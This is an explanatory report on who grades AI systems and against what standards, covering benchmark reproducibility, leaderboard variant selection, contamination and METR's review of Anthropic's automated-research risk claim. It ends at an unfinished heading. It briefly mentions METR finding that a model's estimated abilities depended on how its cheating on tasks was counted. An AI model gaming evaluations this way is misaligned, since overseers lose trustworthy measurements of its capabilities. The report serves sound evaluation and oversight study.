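# Independent evaluation of AI systems against public, versioned standards compared with self-assessment

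## Who grades an AI system, and against what?

An assessment of an AI system tries to find out what the system can do, how it behaves, or whether its developer manages it safely. Every assessment needs a grader and something to grade against. For the most capable models, the developer (a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google) has mostly supplied both. It runs the tests and reports them in a system card, a document published with the model that also describes its safeguards. It then decides what the results mean under its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public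 may read.

In older industries, outside firms audit company accounts, and car makers build to safety standards that governments publish. An industry can change who does the grading without changing the criteria, or the reverse, though debates about AI evaluation often treat independent graders and public standards as one reform.

### Graders and what they do

Most of the vocabulary comes from conformity assessment, which means showing that a product, process, system, person or organisation meets specified requirements (*Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US standards agency NIST). In first-party assessment, or self-assessment, an organisation tests or grades its own system or conduct. In second-party assessment, a contractor or customer with a stake in the result does the grading. In third-party assessment, or independent assessment, the grader is a body that does not stand to gain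 from the result and controls its own methods and conclusions.

The official definitions differ slightly from these. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, reserves "second party" for someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a buyer. An investor counts as a first party, as does a consultant whom the maker controls. Consumer-protection regulators count as second parties because they represent users, though most people would consider a regulator an outsider. Because the labels vary, it is safer to ask who controls the grader and who gains from a pass.

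ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organisation's control and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. Both matter in the arrangement Anthropic announced in September 2026, under which the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company. Anthropic pays for the work, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic itself thought pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is somewhere between a second and a third party, because it could choose every test itself and still have a reason to keep its client happy.

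Graders may also evaluate, verify or audit. Evaluation measures or describes a property, such as how many programming tasks a model completes. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms this way and defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The auditor, usually with access to non-public material, aims to establish whether stated information is accurate or whether the organisation meets the applicable standards. Because audits vary in depth, the paper proposes giving each one an assurance level, a stated degree of confidence that the auditor's access and effort can support.

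ISO/IEC also distinguish verification from validation, which AI discussions mostly fail to do. Verification checks claims about past events or results already obtained, while validation confirms only that a claim about future use is plausible. A grader can verify that a model refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests. The claim that the model is safe to release is largely about the future, so no grader, however independent, can check it in the same way.

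### Standards, versions and rubrics

A standard is a written set of requirements or test procedures for judging something. In a versioned standard, every edition carries a number or a date and stays available, and the text changes only through a recorded procedure. The ISO/IEC 17000 vocabulary is an example. The first edition came out in 2004 and the second in May 2020, with a foreword that lists the changes. A corrected version followed that December and, according to its foreword, changed only the price indication. The terms new in 2020 include "independence", "impartiality" and "verification". Anyone can therefore tell from the list of changes that a laboratory calling itself independent "as ISO/IEC 17000 defines it" in 2015 would have been citing a definition that did not exist.

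A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. When answers need judgement, the grader uses a rubric, which sets out the criteria and how to score them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies a rubric to the developers' own policies. One criterion, weighted at 15 percent, is whether third parties replicate the developer's evaluations. OpenAI's framework scored 25 percent on it because OpenAI commits to working with outside evaluators only when it decides that a model warrants deeper testing. Another careful reader might have given it 10 percent, or 40. Graders can also become stricter or more lenient while the rubric's wording stays the same. This is one form of rubric drift, which is any change over time in the criteria, or in how graders apply them, that makes equal scores mean different things.

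### The grid

Crossing the two questions gives four arrangements.

| | The organisation's own criteria | Public, versioned criteria |
|---|---|---|
| **The organisation grades itself** | A developer judges its model under its own safety framework | A US car maker certifies its cars to federal safety standards |
| **An outsider grades** | A reviewer judges a developer's own risk argument | A laboratory tests a product to a published standard |

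OpenAI belongs in the top left when it tests a model for the dangerous capabilities that its own framework tracks. US car makers belong in the top right. The law requires them to certify that their vehicles meet the federal motor vehicle safety standards, according to the road-safety regulator NHTSA (2020), and NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* describes the random tests the agency uses to check those vehicles. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, belongs in the bottom left because it reviewed Anthropic's argument that one of its models posed a "very low" risk of catastrophe through automating research. Independent testing laboratories usually work in the bottom right, and ANSI, the US standards institute, considers this kind of testing appropriate where the risks of non-compliance are high.

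Many AI results fall between cells. A developer that runs a public benchmark on its own model and publishes the score belongs with the car maker if it follows the benchmark's procedure. If it chooses its own prompts, tools or number of attempts, it is partly grading against its own criteria.

In this grid, "independent" describes the rows and "standardised" the columns, but everyday usage blurs the two terms. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 86 percent of Americans favoured requiring "independent safety standards" for AI developers. The phrase could mean standards that the companies did not write, checks by outsiders, or both. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) calls the arrangement independent evaluation but acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Brundage and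 colleagues treat auditing and standard-setting as separate, because an auditor can hold a company to the law, to industry practice, or merely to the company's own policy.

Outside evaluators often grade an AI system against its developer's own criteria. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) addressed, in part, whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set. If Anthropic moved that threshold next year and METR reviewed it again, readers could not compare the two verdicts without knowing what had changed, even if both reviews were honest and competent. A car maker that tests its own cars against a public standard cannot change the criteria, but it has a strong incentive to find that its cars pass. An outside grader makes a result easier to believe, and a fixed version of the standard makes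 it possible to compare results.

### What a complete claim names

A typical announcement might read "the model scored 85%". From that alone, nobody could repeat the test or show the number to be wrong.

A score needs to state the exact version and configuration of the model tested, because a different mode can amount to a different system. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied how people report flaws in AI systems, and developers told the researchers that one model can be used in many products and services. A single name such as Claude covers several model families, versions and modes (with extended thinking, for example), and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most of the flaw-reporting systems in the survey recorded only the model's name, or left the other details to free text.

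A score also depends on the criterion and its version. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks and a model gets 408 right, or about 82 percent. The maintainers then find 20 faulty tasks, all of which the model had failed, and drop them from version 2.0. The same answers now earn 408 out of 480, or 85 percent. The number of tasks affects how precise the score is. A model that gets 34 out of 40 right also scores 85 percent, but if the tasks are a random sample of a larger field, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, compared with about 3 points for 408 out of 480.

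The test procedure can greatly change a model's score. Some testers allow one attempt per task, while others count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. If a model has a 32 percent chance of solving each task on a single attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.68⁵, or about 85 percent. Two testers could therefore accurately report 32 percent and 85 percent for the same model on the same tasks. The procedure also includes access to tools, the prompts and the scoring method.

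That leaves the grader and the date. Readers need to know who ran the test and who paid for it, so that they can allow for motive. They need the date because developers keep altering systems already in use. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. Filled in, the announcement might read:

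> On 3 November 2026, Laboratory L, which the developer paid, tested version 4.1 of Model M on all 480 tasks of Benchmark B, version 2.0. L ran the test through the model's programming interface, with extended thinking on and no web access, and gave the model one attempt at each task. L marked the answers with the published key and found 408 correct, or 85 percent.

Much of this is ordinary practice in conformity assessment. As ISO/IEC defines it, a scheme (the rulebook for a type of assessment) identifies the object being assessed, the requirements and the method. Kalkar and colleagues want a verification record to also list the permitted uses, the operating environment and whatever the evaluator left out. They think a finding about one version or setting should not automatically apply to another.

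Safety claims are much harder to specify fully than scores. The claim that "catastrophic risk is very low" would have to define what counts as a catastrophe, how improbable "very low" is, over what period, and with which safeguards running. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are at present too general and imprecise for anyone to "verify" or "disprove" them cleanly. She wants outsiders to form their own hypotheses about the risk instead, gather evidence and publish as much of it as they can. If she is right, an outside grader can establish little by only checking a developer's claims.

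### Insiders and outsiders

The argument for self-assessment is that a developer's staff can test a model during training and read its logs without asking permission, while outsiders usually start later and see less. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers restricting what evaluators could learn about a model and demanding results on very short deadlines. They also accept that a developer's internal testing is sometimes enough, depending on what people will use the system for.

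However, a developer has a stake in the result of its own evaluation because it gains from releasing the model on schedule. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. They add that members of a close-knit team talk one another out of their doubts, even in good faith. An outsider has less reason to pass the model and has not spent a year building it.

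*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) goes further, arguing that AI companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products, however sophisticated their methods, just as companies cannot audit their own accounts. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because American car makers do certify their own cars. But they cannot write the safety standards themselves or keep the regulator from testing a car. Self-assessment may be tolerable when the company does not control the criteria and someone else makes spot checks, but most AI self-assessment has met neither condition.

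Some developers are now trying to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive such access, with the aim of helping evaluators understand a company's systems as well as the company does. Kalkar and colleagues object that such access depends on the goodwill of a few companies, which set its terms. For its November review, METR had extensive non-public data from Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published text, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

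## Do the capability scores that developers publish survive independent re-testing?

The most direct way to check a developer's score is to run the same benchmark on the same model. On one widely used science test, re-runs mostly reproduce the published scores. On other benchmarks, there is less evidence and it looks worse. A developer can also get a flattering score in several ways that a re-test would not detect, because it would produce the same score.

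### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts can answer and most other people get wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks on leading models, compared developers' scores on this test with its own results. For each developer, it used the best-performing model released between 2023 and 2025 that it had also tested itself. The developers' figures came mostly from release papers, blog posts and model pages.

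| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Standard error | Gap | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 | 0.62 |
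| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 | −1.00 |

Epoch AI treated its own score as the true average and its standard error as the spread, then calculated how many standard errors away the developer's figure lay. For GPT-5:

z = (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2 ≈ 0.55

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 59 percent of the time. Statisticians usually call a difference significant when chance would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time, which corresponds to a z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96. No model's gap came close to that threshold, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. It also found no evidence that developers raised their scores by sampling many answers to each question and submitting the most common one.

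However, with standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, the test detects a difference only when a developer's score exceeds Epoch AI's by 3.9 to 6.3 points, depending on the standard error. At a standard error of 2.7 points, it would miss a score inflated by 5 points more than half the time. Five points is twice the gap between the highest and lowest of Epoch AI's scores for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

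Across the eight models, the gaps average +0.7 points, with a standard error of about 1 (the square root of the summed squared errors, divided by eight). The 95 percent interval runs from roughly −1.2 to +2.5. Routine inflation of 3 points or more on this benchmark looks unlikely, but inflation of a point or two would fit the data.

Even that calculation probably overstates the noise. Epoch AI's standard errors mostly reflect which questions happened to be in the test. For a model that gets 73 percent right, using 198 questions produces a standard error of about 3.1 points, nearly all of the 3.2 in the table. But the developer and Epoch AI used the same 198 questions, so this error affects both scores and largely cancels out of the difference between them. Comparing the answers question by question would be much more sensitive.

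The Mistral row also isn't comparable with the others, because Mistral published no GPQA score and Epoch AI used a figure from an outside evaluator that the company had endorsed. Without it, six of the seven remaining gaps are positive and the average is +1.1 points. Given that those gaps scatter by only about 1 point, chance would produce such an average about one time in forty. With Mistral included, the effect can't be distinguished from noise. Developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond may therefore be slightly high, by around a point, but eight models are too few to settle it.

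At least one discrepancy outside the table is much bigger. Anthropic reported 65 percent on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024. Epoch AI reports a mean of 55 percent over 16 runs on its benchmarking page, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in test settings, but it could not identify which ones, because testers often don't publish the prompt or the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are).

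### A larger gap across more benchmarks

*Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026), a project from the AI safety research fellowship SPAR, compared developers' scores with independent ones across multiple tests, using data up to March 2026. Donahue found that developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, and SPAR gives the 95 percent interval as 3.51 to 6.55. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

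Donahue compared pairs of scores for the same model on the same benchmark, one from the developer and one from an outsider. The scores came from three public collections, and Donahue used language models to work out when two names referred to the same thing, since "GPT-5 (high)" in one database might be "gpt-5-high" in another. Donahue also checked whether the benchmark version and test set-up matched. Several thousand scores yielded 194 matched pairs, and only 15 benchmarks had enough pairs to be useful.

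The 5.0-point average deserves less confidence than its interval suggests. SPAR's *How We Built This* acknowledges that a single language model did the verifying, that coverage is sparse, and that the sample leans towards models that outsiders chose to test. An audit of the method found 27 problems. The serious ones included a bias towards reasoning variants when choosing which version of a model to compare, rough conversions of scores to a common scale, and arbitrary cut-offs for outliers. The 194 pairs also share models, benchmarks and a handful of testers, so they provide less information than 194 separate experiments would. The presentation is somewhat careless too. The p-value for the difference between American and Chinese developers is 0.29 on one page and 0.13 on another, and a pair with a gap of 0.2 points is called "typical" although the average gap is 25 times as large.

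That odd example is from GPQA Diamond, where the developer of MiMo-V2-Flash reported 83.7 percent and the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 83.5. If other GPQA pairs are similarly close, Donahue's result is compatible with Epoch AI's, and most of the 5 points must come from other benchmarks.

### Differences in the test set-up

GPQA Diamond is one of the simplest benchmarks to run. The tester sends the model a question with four options and records the letter it picks. In a post on why benchmarking is hard, Epoch AI compared four public libraries that run the benchmark and found that each used a different prompt, with default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried various prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, its average score ranged from 74 to 80 percent. Because the benchmark has only 198 questions, Epoch AI could not tell whether these differences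 were due to chance.

Testers have more choices to make when they test agents, where the model uses tools to work through a task in many steps. The model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions and feeds the results back to it. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percent and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 percent. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that its model's score on another agent benchmark differed by 23 points depending on which programming interface the tester used to reach the model.

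Even the number of questions can vary. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its models o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solved 70 percent of those 477 could have scored from about 67 to 71 percent on the full set, depending on its results on the other 23.

A developer's score can be higher than an independent one without being inflated, because most of the mistakes that an outside tester can make lower the score. When Epoch AI ran open-weight models through various hosting companies, it got back error messages, empty replies and answers that stopped halfway, which it counted as failures for the purpose of that experiment. Formatting problems can also lower scores. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15 percent on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's runs, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, because it did not present its answers in the required form.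 A developer is much less likely to make these mistakes with its own model, because it knows which settings suit the model and has a strong incentive to find bugs that lower the score.

A good prompt can raise a score by as much as Donahue's whole gap. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, used a prompt from the Chinese developer Z.ai when it tested that company's model GLM-5.2 on mathematics. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without that prompt. A developer who uses its best prompt and a tester who uses one prompt for every model can both report accurate scores that differ by that much. The developer's score is closer to what the model can do when set up well, while the standard prompt is better for comparing models.

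Developers seem to use prompts that favour their own models. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search and sort it. For most of them, the published score was higher than the median score across a range of plausible prompts. This may happen without any intent to deceive, since a team that tries several prompts during development will naturally report the one that worked. The finding may not apply to chatbots, where the prompt usually matters less on simple tests.

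Agreement between testers also needs careful interpretation. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and the mathematics test AIME 2026 to rule out errors in its own set-up. Epoch AI describes evaluators experimenting at length with hosting services until they can replicate known scores. This is sensible engineering, but testers who stop looking for bugs once their score matches the developer's will rarely report a shortfall. Some of the agreement on GPQA Diamond may have arisen this way.

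### Which benchmarks the developer reports

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April 2026 and reproduced the developer's GPQA Diamond score, but found the model less capable than DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks suggested. On those benchmarks, V4 looked about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both around two months old at the time. On CAISI's own set of nine benchmarks, it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

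The individual scores show how both could be true. V4 scored 90 percent on GPQA Diamond and Opus 4.6 scored 91. V4 was slightly ahead on all three mathematics tests. But on PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, and DeepSeek's report did not include it.

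To combine the nine benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. It converts the abilities to a scale on which a model that scores 200 points higher has three times the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999.

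CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, which guards against cherry-picking. But it gave equal weight to five domains, and a tester who gave most of the weight to mathematics would have found no lag behind Opus 4.6. CAISI is also an American agency ranking a Chinese model against American ones, and outsiders cannot rerun its private tests to check the results.

Evaluators keep some tests private to prevent contamination, which happens when a model has seen the benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, during training. An ordinary re-test cannot detect contamination, because the outside evaluator asks the same questions and the model has the same advantage, so its score is inflated again. Donahue's matched pairs have this limitation. Epoch AI warns about contamination on its benchmarking page, particularly for MATH Level 5, a popular set of mathematics problems.

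Contamination is a possible explanation for the gap between GLM-5.2's results on public and private tests. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. On PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI describes as uncontaminated, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 percent. The standard errors are 4.5 and 4.0, so the 19-point difference is about three times what chance would typically produce. On the public GPQA Diamond benchmark, however, GLM-5.2 was marginally ahead of Opus 4.8. Its training data may have included material that resembles the public tests, or it may simply be worse at translating programs than at the kinds of coding Z.ai measured. One private benchmark is not enough to determine which explanation is right. CAISI did agree that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight coding model at its release.

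A high score can also reflect something other than skill at the task, such as cheating. METR (2026) found that its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities depended heavily on how it counted the model's cheating, so it considered none of the resulting figures robust.

### When the tested model is not the released one

In December 2024 OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 with a score of about 25 percent on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had built with OpenAI's funding. Earlier models had solved around 2 percent. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI's own test of that version gave about 10 percent. The December score came from a run with a lot of computing power, and the released o3 was a different version, tuned for everyday use and speed. Epoch AI had also used a later edition of the problem set. The scores could therefore differ without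 either side having made a mistake, but anyone who relied on the December figure would have greatly overestimated the released model's mathematical ability.

The same month, a dispute arose over the version of Llama 4 that Meta had entered in Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by the company LMArena. Users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each system. Meta's entry was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". LMArena explained in a statement, reproduced by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), that this version was customised to appeal to human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena added the publicly available version to the leaderboard, published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests and tightened its policy.

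The outside grading worked as intended here. Real users voted without knowing which model was which, and Meta could not influence how LMArena counted the votes. But the users were voting on a model that people could not download.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that LMArena let a few large companies test many private variants at once and make public only the one they preferred, while academic laboratories tested none. It also reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena before Llama 4, and another 16 on the separate image leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. They disclosed this, and also that Cohere had submitted private variants for the study.

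### The best of several equal variants

Testing many variants and publishing only the highest score raises the published score even if no variant is better than the rest. Suppose a developer has ten variants that would each score exactly 80 percent on a test with unlimited questions. On a real test of 256 questions, each score would have a random error with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. One variant might get 78, another 81 and another 84, and the developer would publish the 84.

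The average size of this bonus follows from a known property of the bell curve: the largest of ten independent draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. So the published score is too high by

1.54 × 2.5 ≈ 3.8 points

on average. With two variants the bonus is about 1.4 points, with five 2.9, and with 27 about 5.0. It grows quickly at first and then slowly, so much of the damage comes from the first few attempts. An outsider who re-tested the winner would on average find it back at 80. But if the outsider's standard error was also 2.5, the z-test that Epoch AI used would need a gap of 4.9 points to register, and a typical case of best-of-ten selection would pass.

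The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Variants tested on the same fixed set of questions share some of their error, because an unusually easy set raises all their scores. If half of the variance is shared, the bonus from ten variants falls to about 2.7 points. Independence is a better assumption on Chatbot Arena, where different users judge each variant on different prompts.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same effect for teams that try many configurations of one system. By its rule of thumb, the bias grows roughly as σ√(2 ln H)/√M, where H is the number of configurations, M the number of test questions and σ the noise on a single question. For ten configurations and the numbers above, this gives 5.4 points. The rule gives an upper limit, and the measured bias stayed below it. In simulated contests between two systems of identical quality, the one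 that had tried more configurations won 71 to 88 percent of the time.

Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real leaderboard. They entered two copies of the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena that they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models from other developers between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap could be due to chance, but a developer who could keep the better result would have gained four places. Two somewhat different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper's simulations are a less useful guide to the size of the effect, since one passage reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and another reports about 50 points from twenty.

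LMArena disputed parts of the paper. In its first reply, which Willison quotes, it stressed that it publishes a score only for the model that the developer releases. As Willison objected, this doesn't address the problem, because the developer picked that model for its score. LMArena's fuller response, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, argued that the bias fades quickly as new votes arrive after release. The company promised that whenever a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until it had collected 2,000 fresh votes.

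New votes reduce the bias from luck, though perhaps less quickly than LMArena suggests. LMArena had previously announced scores once a model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. If old and new votes count equally, a model with 2,000 old votes needs another 2,000 to halve the bias and 18,000 to cut it to a tenth. Discarding the old votes would remove the bias immediately.

Private testing also lets a developer learn which of its variants Arena voters like best and release that one. When the variants really do differ, collecting new votes doesn't correct for this, because the score accurately measures what Arena voters like. Singh and colleagues found that a model can get much better at pleasing these voters without improving much on other tasks. They trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data and measured its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set that closely follows the Arena's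 rankings. The win rate rose from 23.5 percent with no Arena data to 49.9 percent when Arena data made up 70 percent of the training mix. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data the Arena had produced. They mainly recommended publishing every score permanently, including those of private variants, and limiting each company to a small number of variants at a time, such as three.

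### How much outsiders re-test

Most published scores have never been through any of these checks. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, assembled about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2 percent of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so readers seldom have two scores to compare. That party was often an outsider rather than the developer.

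Where different organisations had reported the same measurement, they disagreed by more than 5 percent in 94 of 181 cases. That count overstates the problem, because the threshold doesn't allow for chance. CAISI's version of one mathematics contest has 30 problems, so two answers are worth 6.7 points. Still, the disagreements are hard to investigate. Reuel and colleagues checked 180 combinations that had scores from both the developer and an outsider to see whether each party had recorded basic settings such as temperature and maximum answer length. On average, the outsiders had filled in 16.6 percent of these fields and the developers none. Reports from developers alone were rare for safety benchmarks, at 0.8 percent, and most common, at 15.1 percent, for agent benchmarks, where the scaffold can move a score by ten points or more.

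Developers also often compare their models with rivals using scores they did not measure themselves. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, drawn at random from 64 linked in a popular software library's documentation. In 22 of them, the developer had copied some or all of the competing models' scores from other reports. Developers had rerun the competitors under a single set-up in only 8. If a developer tunes the prompt for its own model but copies a rival's score that was obtained with a different prompt, the difference in scores may reflect the prompts as much as the models.

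Only 8 of the 40 reports included any third-party evaluation. Two language models coded the reports and a third resolved the cases where they differed. No human checked the results, although the first two models' codes matched fairly well on these items. The sample also leaves out models without a linked paper, which Türkoğlu considers the least documented. Because these are open-weight models, outsiders can still download them and run the missing tests, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. When only the developer can run a model, as with o3 between December 2024 and April 2025, outsiders have only the published score until the developer grants access.

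## Do self-graded safety claims hold up when outsiders check them?

An outsider who doubts a benchmark score can rerun the benchmark. A claim like "the risk of catastrophe from this model is very low" is harder to check because it is the conclusion of an argument, often based on evidence that only the developer holds, such as staff surveys and logs of internal use. An outsider can ask whether the developer described that evidence fairly, whether the conclusion follows from it, and whether the conclusion is true. The answers can differ, since a conclusion may be true even if the developer's evidence doesn't support it.

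A few months without a catastrophe is also weak evidence that a model is safe. If a model had a 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, three months without one would be 99.7 percent likely. At 10 percent per year, it would still be 97.4 percent likely. Outsiders therefore have to examine the safety argument itself, and few have done so publicly.

### A claim about automated research

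The most detailed public example is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, six months before the November review discussed above. Anthropic's February risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models. It concluded that there was a very low risk of one of them causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The fear is that an AI able to do research by itself could greatly speed up dangerous work, including the development of more powerful AI.

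Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other fields because it knows that field best. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, and considered this sufficient to judge the risk low. By then its models had reached the maximum measurable performance on most of its tests of autonomous work, so it based the argument mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

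Anthropic gave METR a non-public supplement with an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research, and the survey questions with details of the follow-up. In correspondence, it also gave examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes and described how staff used the model. METR also had material from a previous review, including answers to more than two dozen questions, and its own measurements of how long a task Claude models can complete.

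The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1 percent and someone who put it at 45 percent would both have chosen that answer. Even if every respondent had chosen it, the result would have been weak evidence that the risk was very low.

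Five of the 16 staff initially gave a different answer, and Anthropic followed up with them. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection, and that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Because Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, this step could only lower the number of worried staff. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

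Eleven of the 16 people chose the lowest option at first. Of the other five, four chose it after the follow-up and one never directly answered the question. METR considered the small sample a minor problem, but the sample size makes the initial disagreement hard to interpret. If the 16 had been a random sample of Anthropic's staff, the share of all staff who would initially have given a different answer could have been anywhere from about 11 to 59 percent.

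METR also thought the wording might have encouraged reassuring answers. Employees read in the survey that it was a main input for ruling in or out "ASL-4", a higher safety level in Anthropic's framework. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR's randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had also left it sceptical that people can judge this effect on their own work.

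The argument also had problems beyond its survey questions. Anthropic did not explicitly argue that AI research would be automated before fields such as dangerous biological research. METR thought this order was probably right but wanted evidence comparing the fields. It also objected that AI could be dangerous well before it automated research completely. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans only chose the direction, AI progress could still accelerate enormously.

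METR graded five of Anthropic's claims separately. These are the grades in its updated review:

| Anthropic's claim, paraphrased | Rigour of the analysis | Adequacy of information | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research in key fields, and is not very close | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
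| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
| The same would hold if every AI developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agrees |
| If confidence in the model's limits falls, the risk reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agrees |

METR accepted the main premise and the conclusion but was unsure about the step between them. It wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of its own test results, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. The lack of such reports is better evidence than the lack of a catastrophe, since people would probably notice such an ability in ordinary use before it did serious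 harm. But Anthropic reached its conclusion in February, before those months of public use, so METR's agreement in May doesn't show that the February argument was good enough.

On 27 April, METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review. The original assessed the risk report as it stood. The updated version accounted for revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make, and dropped two criticisms. The significant one was that Anthropic had counted the missing survey answer as a "no". The minor one was that Anthropic had slightly overstated the result by omitting the word "modest" when describing the software improvements in the question. METR then had no complaints left about how Anthropic presented its evidence, but it still objected to the reasoning. METR recommended that people read the original. The review had caught a factual error that the public could not have found, because the information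 about the unanswered question was private.

In March 2026, METR had reviewed a different Anthropic report on the risks from Opus 4.6. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR again said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In both reviews, an outsider with unusual access found the developer's conclusion more convincing than the argument for it.

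### When the developer's own verdict was strict

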